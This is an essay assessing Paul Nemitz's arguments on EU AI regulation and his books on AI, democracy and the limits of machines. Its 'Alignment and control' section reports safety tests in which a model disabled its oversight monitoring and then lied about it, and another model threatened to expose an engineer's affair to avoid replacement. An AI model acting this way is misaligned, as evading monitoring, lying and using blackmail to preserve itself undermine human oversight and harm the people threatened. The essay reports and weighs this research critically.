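In late 2020 Nemitz and Konstantinos Karachalios, who worked on standards at the engineers' association IEEE, started planning a group of experts from both sides of the Atlantic. They sent the invitations soon after the storming of the US Capitol, as Nemitz recounts in *Democracy through law*. He wrote the first draft of the group's manifesto, and Marietje Schaake, a former Dutch member of the European Parliament, wrote the second. The group published the manifesto in June 2021.

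The manifesto repeats the first level of his scheme, that governments and legislators should be able to assess technology themselves and should publish the results, so that they depend less on what companies tell them. It also calls for stronger obligations on the largest companies and for laws that are "not only enacted but also enforced".

The group then wrote a second manifesto, with ten recommendations, devoted to enforcement. According to Carnegie Council's *A Manifesto on Enforcing Law in the Age of "Artificial Intelligence"* (2022), the group presented it in Rome in October 2022, and Nemitz was one of 14 contributors. He had good reason to focus on enforcement. The GDPR had been in force for four years, and he later cited a noyb figure that fewer than 1.3% of complaints under it lead to a fine. The figure is a crude measure because an authority can resolve a complaint without a fine,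 but it suggests that companies have little to fear from a single complaint.

### The Code of Practice

The AI Act sets broad duties for providers of general-purpose AI models. All providers must document their models and respect copyright, and those with the most powerful models must also assess and reduce large-scale risks. The Code of Practice describes in detail how to meet these duties. Thirteen experts chaired the drafting, which began in September 2024 and involved about 1,000 participants from companies, universities and civil society.

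In *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (June 2025), Nemitz and Amin Oueslati, who works on AI governance at the non-profit The Future Society, complained that the Commission had given a few leading American companies private meetings and exclusive access to the latest draft. They argue that some in the EU measured the Code's success by how many big companies signed it, which allowed those companies to demand a weaker text in return for signing. Meta had announced in February that it would not sign, months before the text was final.

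They advised the Commission to worry less about signatures. The Commission can make the Code the official standard even if companies refuse to sign, and a company that doesn't sign still has to show that its own measures are equally effective. They also expect American courts to treat ignoring the Code as negligence and to award punitive damages for it, which is much more speculative. The final Code came out on 10 July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it, but Meta did not.

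Nemitz was harsher half a year later, in his January 2026 essay *EU digital policy in 2025*. He reports that critics regard the "voluntary codes of conduct" of 2025 as toothless and as ethics washing, and he gives no sign of disagreeing. He names neither the critics nor the Code of Practice, but his description fits the Code.

The charge is mostly wrong, because the binding rules already exist and have applied to new models since August 2025. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company has these duties whether or not it signs the Code, as Nemitz and Oueslati had themselves explained. This puts the Code in a much stronger position than the 2016 hate speech code.

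He also faults the codes for lacking fines of up to 7% of turnover and a rights impact assessment, but neither was meant for model providers. The Act sets those fines for banned practices and requires the assessment from organisations that use high-risk AI, such as the welfare office.

Part of his complaint still holds. For the first year the Commission could not fine anyone for breaking the rules on general-purpose models, so a lot depended on the companies' goodwill. The private meetings are a more lasting problem. If Nemitz and Oueslati describe them correctly, a few companies had a special say in what counts as obeying the law. This is ordinary lobbying rather than ethics washing, and the remedy is to give everyone the same drafts at the same time.

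### The Digital Omnibus

The January essay was aimed mainly at the Digital Omnibus, which the Commission had proposed in November 2025. One half of the package amends the AI Act and is now law. Members of the European Parliament approved it in June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the Parliament's *AI Act* (2026). It entered into force on 27 July (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*), six days before most of the high-risk rules would have applied.

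Those rules now have two new dates, which Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* sets out:

- 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as the welfare software
- 2 August 2028 for AI that is part of a product, such as a medical device

The delay covers Article 27. Articles 72 and 86 are in other chapters of the Act, but they concern only high-risk systems, so they probably won't matter much until the delay ends either.

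The amendments also tighten the Act in one respect. From 2 December 2026, they ban AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, as the Slovenian regulator AKOS explains in its guide *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*.

Nemitz objected that companies had already had enough time to prepare, both during the negotiations and afterwards. He especially criticized the argument that the rules could not apply until technical standards were ready. He wrote that industry representatives sit on the bodies that write these standards and were blocking them, so the delay let them decide when a democratic law takes effect. He has a point, because the Act's duties don't depend on the standards, which are only a convenient way to prove compliance. But without standards a small company has to guess what an "appropriate" level of accuracy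 is, and Nemitz gives no evidence that anyone blocked the work. He also puts the delay at two to three years, but it is sixteen months for stand-alone systems and twelve for products.

The other half of the package would amend the GDPR. Here Nemitz relies almost entirely on an analysis by noyb, of which he is a member. The group warned that the Commission would narrow the definition of personal data and let companies train AI on such data without consent by citing a "legitimate interest".

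The member states have since rejected the first change and kept the existing definition in their negotiating position of October 2026, as White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. They do want to allow AI training on the basis of legitimate interest, though people could object to it, according to Rudl (2026) in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*. Europe's data protection authorities had already accepted in December 2024 that legitimate interest can sometimes justify AI training, so Max Schrems of noyb overstated the case for ordinary personal data when he called the Commission's version a blank cheque for tech giants. Allowing AI training on sensitive data, such as health records, on the same basis would be a bigger step, which the member states want to permit with safeguards.

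Nothing has changed in the GDPR yet. Negotiations can't start until Parliament has its own position, which Rudl expected in February 2027. That date now looks doubtful. *Digital Omnibus*, a December 2026 update from the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv, reports that Parliament has paused its talks because of a split in its largest group, the centre-right EPP.

Nemitz's best objection is that the Commission proposed the package without a thorough impact assessment, which Turki (2026) also notes in *Digitaler Omnibus*. This was a fair complaint from someone who had spent years asking legislators to study a technology before acting on it. He also suspected American pressure. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament who works on the AI Act, similarly said that many of the changes mirrored requests from US tech companies, according to IAPP's *European Parliament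 LIBE hearing tackles Digital Omnibus skepticism*.

CCIA Europe, a lobby group for firms such as Google and Amazon, called for a "more ambitious, all-encompassing review" of the EU's digital rules, according to Agence Europe's *Omnibus simplification package marks start of long battle over EU's digital framework*. A lobby group would presumably say this about most regulation, so its call is weak evidence that the rules are too heavy.

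The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the AI Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems. She considers the amendments "more cosmetic than real", because they mostly buy time. She and Nemitz both think the delay was a mistake, but he wanted the EU to enforce the rules in 2026 and she wanted it to rewrite them. Experience with the rules would help settle which of them is right, but because of the delay there won't be much of it before 2028.

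## The books on human freedom, democracy and AI

Nemitz turned the argument of his 2018 paper into a book, *Prinzip Mensch*, with Matthias Pfeffer, a journalist and old friend from university. It came out in Germany in July 2020, and an updated English edition, *The Human Imperative*, followed in 2023. They wrote their next book with Jürgen Pfeffer, a professor of computational social science in Munich who is not related to Matthias. *The Open Future and Its Enemies* appeared in April 2026, and the German version, *Die offene Zukunft und ihre Feinde*, in June. The Foundation for European Progressive Studies, a think tank close to Europe's social democratic parties, co-published the English version with money from the European Parliament.

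### The human principle

Nemitz and Pfeffer's "human principle" is that people should benefit from digital technology and keep control of it, so that a humane future of their own choosing remains possible. The German title echoes Ernst Bloch's *Das Prinzip Hoffnung* and Hans Jonas's *Das Prinzip Verantwortung* (1979; in English, *The Imperative of Responsibility*), two philosophical works that influenced Nemitz and Pfeffer in their youth. Jonas's book matters much more to their argument.

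Jonas argued that modern technology lets people change the world far away and far into the future, but their ability to predict the consequences has not kept up. He concluded that the possibility of very serious damage is reason enough to hold back. Nemitz and Pfeffer treat this idea as the foundation of the EU's precautionary principle. If a technology might do grave long-term harm, politicians have to make the hard decisions now.

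Jonas worried mainly about the survival of humanity and nature, and Nemitz and Pfeffer extend his reasoning to freedom and democracy. In the foreword to the English edition, they compare the loss of freedom to climate change, because a population under constant surveillance and manipulation might be unable to regain it. This is a good reason to act early, since repealing a rule that turned out to be too strict is easier than ending a dictatorship.

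The principle is less useful for deciding which dangers to act on, since people can imagine a serious harm from almost any technology. In an interview about Hendrix's *How to Confront the Threat of AI Dictatorship* (2026), Nemitz responded that lawmakers who wait for observed damage will regularly act too late, and that a serious danger which follows from sound scientific reasoning should be enough reason to act. Yet in the same interview he complained that the Commission's proposals to loosen digital law were "largely not based on empirics". He didn't defend this double standard, though he could have argued that whoever wants to remove a protection should carry the burden of proof.

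### Journalism and public debate

The 2018 paper treated journalism briefly, mostly as a business that was losing its advertising revenue. *Prinzip Mensch* devotes one of its seven parts to the public sphere, the philosopher Jürgen Habermas's term for the space where citizens form opinions through debate. Nemitz and Pfeffer argue that markets and democracy both assume that free people can reach good decisions by communicating and reasoning. If someone distorts the information or manipulates the people, elections still take place but lose much of their purpose.

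In October 2020, three months after the book came out, Britain's data protection regulator contradicted one of their examples, the claim that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had used Facebook data to influence the Brexit vote substantially. The regulator reported that the firm had not taken part in the referendum campaign beyond some early enquiries. Changing people's votes is much harder than collecting their data, though it was bad enough that Facebook let outsiders harvest the data of millions of users.

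The argument about personalisation is stronger. Pfeffer and colleagues quote a YouTube manager who doubted that the platform has power over opinion, because its algorithm doesn't show everyone the same content. They reply that this makes the problem worse, because citizens who see different things have less in common to debate. They also cite an analysis that found visits from Google to news sites fell by about 25% in a year as AI summaries answered people's questions directly. They propose making platforms responsible for content, as news organisations are. That would be risky, because a platform, unlike a newspaper, doesn't choose everything it publishes, and liability for millions of posts would give it a strong incentive to delete anything doubtful.

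The rest of the programme in *Prinzip Mensch* goes well beyond the 2018 paper, which concentrated on AI law. Among other things, Nemitz and Pfeffer want lawmakers to:

- break up the big digital companies under competition law
- make messaging services and social networks connect with one another, so that people can leave one without losing their contacts
- regulate online election advertising and secure the independence of journalism
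- support platforms that serve the public, and trustees who look after personal data
- keep a regular account of how much surveillance people are under in total

The EU has since done part of this. The Digital Markets Act of 2022 requires the largest messaging services to open up to competitors, and a separate regulation on political advertising has applied since October 2025. In the 2023 foreword, Nemitz and Pfeffer say that their work inspired much of the thinking behind the AI Act, but they cite only the 2018 paper itself as support.

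### What reviewers thought

In a long review, *Künstliche Intelligenz und technologische Macht*, the sociologist G. Günter Voß (2021) called the German book an inspiring and very timely manifesto. He especially liked its practical proposals for regulation and its history of the "Californian ideology", the mixture of hippie culture, cybernetics and free-market thinking that Nemitz and Pfeffer find behind Silicon Valley.

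He criticized the book for jumping between surveys of the digital economy and philosophical digressions, some of them at the level of an introductory course, without reaching a position of its own. He thought that readers who wanted to know what the title adds might as well read Jonas, and that AI is a side issue despite the subtitle. He also found the book's treatment of the GDPR too kind, its coverage of Chinese companies too thin, and its expectations of the EU higher than the EU's condition justifies.

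The complaint about originality is fair to make of the philosophy, since the human principle is mostly Jonas's ideas applied to computers, but it matters less for a book meant mainly to persuade politicians. Warmer reactions appear in the opening pages of the English edition, where publishers print only praise. Alex Pentland of MIT said there that the book shows "a clear path forward", and Janosch Delcker of *Politico* called it the book that Silicon Valley won't like.

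The 2026 book addresses Voß's complaint about AI. One of its authors is a computer scientist, and it has a full chapter on the limits of the technology, though that chapter is its weakest.

### The open future

The title of the 2026 book comes from Karl Popper's *The Open Society and Its Enemies*, a defence of democracy against thinkers who believed that history follows a fixed course. Pfeffer and colleagues similarly defend democracy against people who believe that AI can calculate the future.

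The books take their main idea, natality, from the German-American political theorist Hannah Arendt. It means that every person is born unique and able to begin something new. By acting together in politics, people can do the same on a larger scale. The future is therefore open, because it depends partly on decisions that nobody has made yet. AI, by contrast, calculates probabilities from past data. Anyone who lets it make the decisions gets a false sense of security and gives up some of the freedom to choose a different future. Predictions can also be self-fulfilling. If the police send more patrols wherever software predicts crime, they will record more crime there.

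The future is surely open in this sense, but that is a problem for human planners too. Forecasts can also be useful without being perfect, as weather forecasts are. The authors add that quantum physics makes individual particles unpredictable, but this doesn't help their case, because a random event in an atom is not a free decision.

Their account of AI is partly right. They had ChatGPT continue the opening line of a fairy tale a hundred times, and the story began with a "small village" 60 times and a "small kingdom" 14 times. This illustrates well how a language model picks likely words. They also retell a case from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in which a system seemed to detect Covid-19 in chest X-rays. The positive images came from adults and the negative ones from children, so the system had learned to tell adults from children. A hospital that relied on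 it would have had the false security the authors describe.

But such failures don't show that AI can only repeat the past. People also learn from past experience, and many AI systems do more than imitate. In reinforcement learning, which the authors themselves describe, a system tries out actions and keeps those that work, including some that no person has tried.

### What Gödel and Turing proved

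To show that the limits of AI are permanent, Pfeffer and colleagues turn to two famous results in logic.

In 1931, Kurt Gödel proved his incompleteness theorems about formal systems, which are sets of axioms and rules for proving mathematical statements. For any such system that covers basic arithmetic, he showed how to construct a statement that amounts to "this system cannot prove this statement". If the system proved the statement, it would have proved something false. So if the system is reliable, the statement is true and the system can't prove it. The second theorem is that a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency.

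Some computer programs finish and others run forever. Computer scientists call the task of predicting which will happen the halting problem, and in 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can do it correctly for every program and every input. Suppose one could. A programmer could then write a new program that runs the predictor on its own code and does the opposite, running forever if the prediction is "stops" and stopping if the prediction is "runs forever". The predictor would be wrong about this program, so no perfect predictor can exist.

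The authors describe these limits as insurmountable even for the most intelligent AI. That is correct, but people can't overcome them either. A program that searches for a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem will never stop, and mathematicians needed more than 350 years to find that out. No human has a general method for determining whether a program will stop.

Gödel's theorems could show that AI is below human ability only if people could escape the limits the theorems place on machines. The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that people can, because a person can see that Gödel's statement is true although the system can't prove it. However, the person knows only that if the system is consistent, the statement is true, and a computer can prove that too. Pfeffer and colleagues don't rely on Lucas, and they concede that all thinking, "whether machine or human", is limited and fallible.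 Given that concession, they can't use the theorems to show that humans have an advantage.

They also infer from Turing that a machine more intelligent than humans would have to be more fallible. This doesn't follow, because Turing ruled out a perfect record across all possible cases, not a better record than ours. Chess programs make mistakes, but far fewer than the world champion does.

The halting problem does help the authors in one way, because it implies that no general test can determine, for every possible program, whether it will behave safely. Engineers can still prove things about particular programs, especially ones they designed to be verified. The theorem is therefore a reason to be careful about controlling AI, but it has no bearing on how capable AI can become.

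### Innovation after the autumn of 2026

The book's boldest claim is that innovation "will remain unattainable for AI for the foreseeable future". The German version, published later, has "sehr lange" ("a very long time") in place of "the foreseeable future".

Events refuted this about half a year later. In October 2026 OpenAI's AI disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a central assumption of theoretical computer science. The hypothesis concerned 3-SAT, a logic puzzle in which one has to set many variables to "true" or "false" so that a long list of conditions holds. Researchers had assumed for more than two decades that every method for solving it needs exponential time in the worst case, so that the work multiplies as variables are added. Lance Fortnow reported that month in *The Exponential Time Refutation* that the disproof came with a computer-checked version. Anthropic published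 its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, and said that one of its models had found the core algorithm without human input.

Pfeffer and colleagues write that language models represent only the average of human knowledge. An average of what researchers had written about 3-SAT would have repeated the hypothesis instead of overturning it.

One defence of the book's claim is that people posed the question about 3-SAT, and Nemitz told Hendrix that mathematics can't explain which question a professor of mathematics will ask next. But solving a problem that somebody else posed is still innovation by the book's own definition, which is inventing new things to "overcome challenges and solve problems". A better defence is that a machine can check its own work in mathematics, because a proof is either valid or not, while nobody has a program that checks whether a pension reform is fair.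 Success in mathematics therefore doesn't show that AI has good political judgement. However, that defence would support a much narrower claim than the book's.

### Dictatorship without superintelligence

The "AI dictatorship" of the subtitle is a political system. Pfeffer and colleagues argue that it needs no superintelligence, only an alliance between very rich companies and very powerful states. The companies collect personal data, combine them into profiles and use these to predict and influence behaviour. A government with access to such tools can watch its opponents and increasingly replace force with manipulation. Pfeffer and colleagues see this happening in China and fear it in the United States under Donald Trump, where some technology investors have taken up the "Dark Enlightenment", a school of thought that favours replacing elected government with something like a chief executive.

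They are right that none of this requires superintelligence. Cameras, phone records and face recognition already help governments to find dissidents, and AI lets them do it with fewer people. The evidence for mass manipulation is thinner. They cite an experiment in which people followed ChatGPT's advice on moral dilemmas even when they knew its source. That result is worrying, but influencing one answer in an experiment is far from lasting control over a population that also has friends, newspapers and rival chatbots.

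It is also unclear how stable the alliance is. In May 2026 Nemitz told Hendrix that he felt the worst was over, citing changes of government in Poland and Hungary and a recent OpenAI policy paper, which he read as a sign that the industry was preparing for life after Trump. If companies change course when the polls shift, they are opportunists rather than committed enemies of democracy, and elections still have some power over them. In that case, an AI dictatorship is more a danger to guard against than where the West is heading. Nemitz still has good reason for urgency, because a democracy lost under total surveillance would be very hard to recover.

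### Alignment and control

Researchers usually call an AI system aligned if it pursues the goals its developers or users intend. Pfeffer and colleagues define the alignment problem more broadly, as the need to bring AI into line with the constitution, the law and the public interest. A system that faithfully helps a company spy on its customers could therefore be aligned in the usual sense but not in theirs.

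They distinguish this from the control problem, the question of how people can control an AI that is superior to them. That problem also includes the political question of who controls the companies and governments that own the technology.

Nemitz came to the problem of controlling AI gradually. His 2018 paper was mainly about corporate power. In 2020 he and Pfeffer distinguished rule *by* technology, where companies or states use it to dominate people, from rule *of* technology, where machines pursue purposes of their own. They considered the first more urgent, but already demanded tests to ensure that AI could never take control. In 2023 they wrote that the risk of an uncontrollable superintelligence might still be low, but that people had to investigate it because the consequences would be massive. The 2026 book discusses control at length, although its introduction still dismisses most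 talk of an imminent superintelligence as a diversion from the power companies have today.

The discussion begins with a weak argument from Pfeffer and colleagues, who claim that people can't control a superintelligence "by definition" because it would be superior in every area. Patients regularly keep some control over surgeons who know far more than they do, through consent, second opinions and courts. Whether anything similar would work on a superintelligent machine is a hard question that can't be settled by definition.

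Their experimental evidence is more interesting. In a 2024 test, an OpenAI model read a planted memo indicating that it was being monitored and might be shut down. It tried to disable the monitoring software, then denied it. In another test, Anthropic's Claude read planted emails showing that an engineer who was about to replace it was having an affair, and it threatened to expose him. They explain that this requires no consciousness or malice, because a system that is switched off can't reach its goal. They go too far when they call such behaviour "logically almost inevitable". OpenAI reported that the model, o1, tried to disable the monitoring in 5% of runs. That rate is alarming in a product with millions of users, but the behaviour isn't inevitable, and developers can try to reduce it.

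As a remedy they discuss a proposal by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, that AI should ask people whenever human values are at stake. Nemitz and Pfeffer recommended it in 2020, but the 2026 book questions it because the AI would have to recognise every such case without error. That requirement is too strict. Russell wants machines to be uncertain about what people want, which gives them a reason to ask and to let people switch them off. Such a system would be useful even if it sometimes failed to ask.

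The book is least consistent about who should do AI safety research. It describes the technical control problem as unsolved and calls for more work on how people can keep control, but it also attacks state-funded AI safety institutes as a way to make taxpayers pay the industry's costs. (It credits the idea to Boris Johnson, although Rishi Sunak's government founded the British institute in 2023.) It would be reasonable to charge the companies for this work but not to do without it, especially as Pfeffer and colleagues want independent inspectors to check AI before it goes on sale, as happens with cars. Those inspectors would need the expertise that the institutes are building.

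### Which conclusions survive

Most of the political programme doesn't depend on the claim that AI can't innovate, and some of it becomes more urgent if the claim is false. An AI that makes discoveries gives its owners more power than one that rewrites old texts, which strengthens the case for competition law and enforcement. The case for independent checks before sale also gets stronger, because a more capable system can do more damage.

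The case for democratic decisions also survives if it rests on legitimacy. Nemitz told Hendrix that people have the legitimacy and abilities to govern themselves. Relying on abilities is now risky, because if citizens deserve to rule only because they think better than machines, every new AI result weakens their claim. But democracies have never given more votes to cleverer people. Citizens have a right to decide because they have to live under the laws, and an AI doesn't gain that right by solving 3-SAT faster.

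The book's assurance that human thinking is the only thing we can trust to solve humanity's problems does not hold up. This also affects one of its firmest demands, that no human being should ever be subject to a machine's decision. Such a ban would do little harm if machines really were bad at anything new, but it could lead to deaths if they are often better than people, for example at spotting a tumour or a dangerous mix of medicines.

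The authors use the Dutch childcare benefits scandal as a warning, and it shows why the choice between people and machines is too simple. The tax authority used software to select families for fraud checks and wrongly demanded huge repayments from many of them. More than a thousand children of affected families went into care, and the government resigned in January 2021. But a parliamentary inquiry also blamed ministers, legislators and judges, because the law let officials reclaim a whole year's benefits over a small mistake. Requiring a human to make every decision would not have saved those families from a harsh law. They needed reasons for the decision and a quick, effective appeal, which people need however good the software is.
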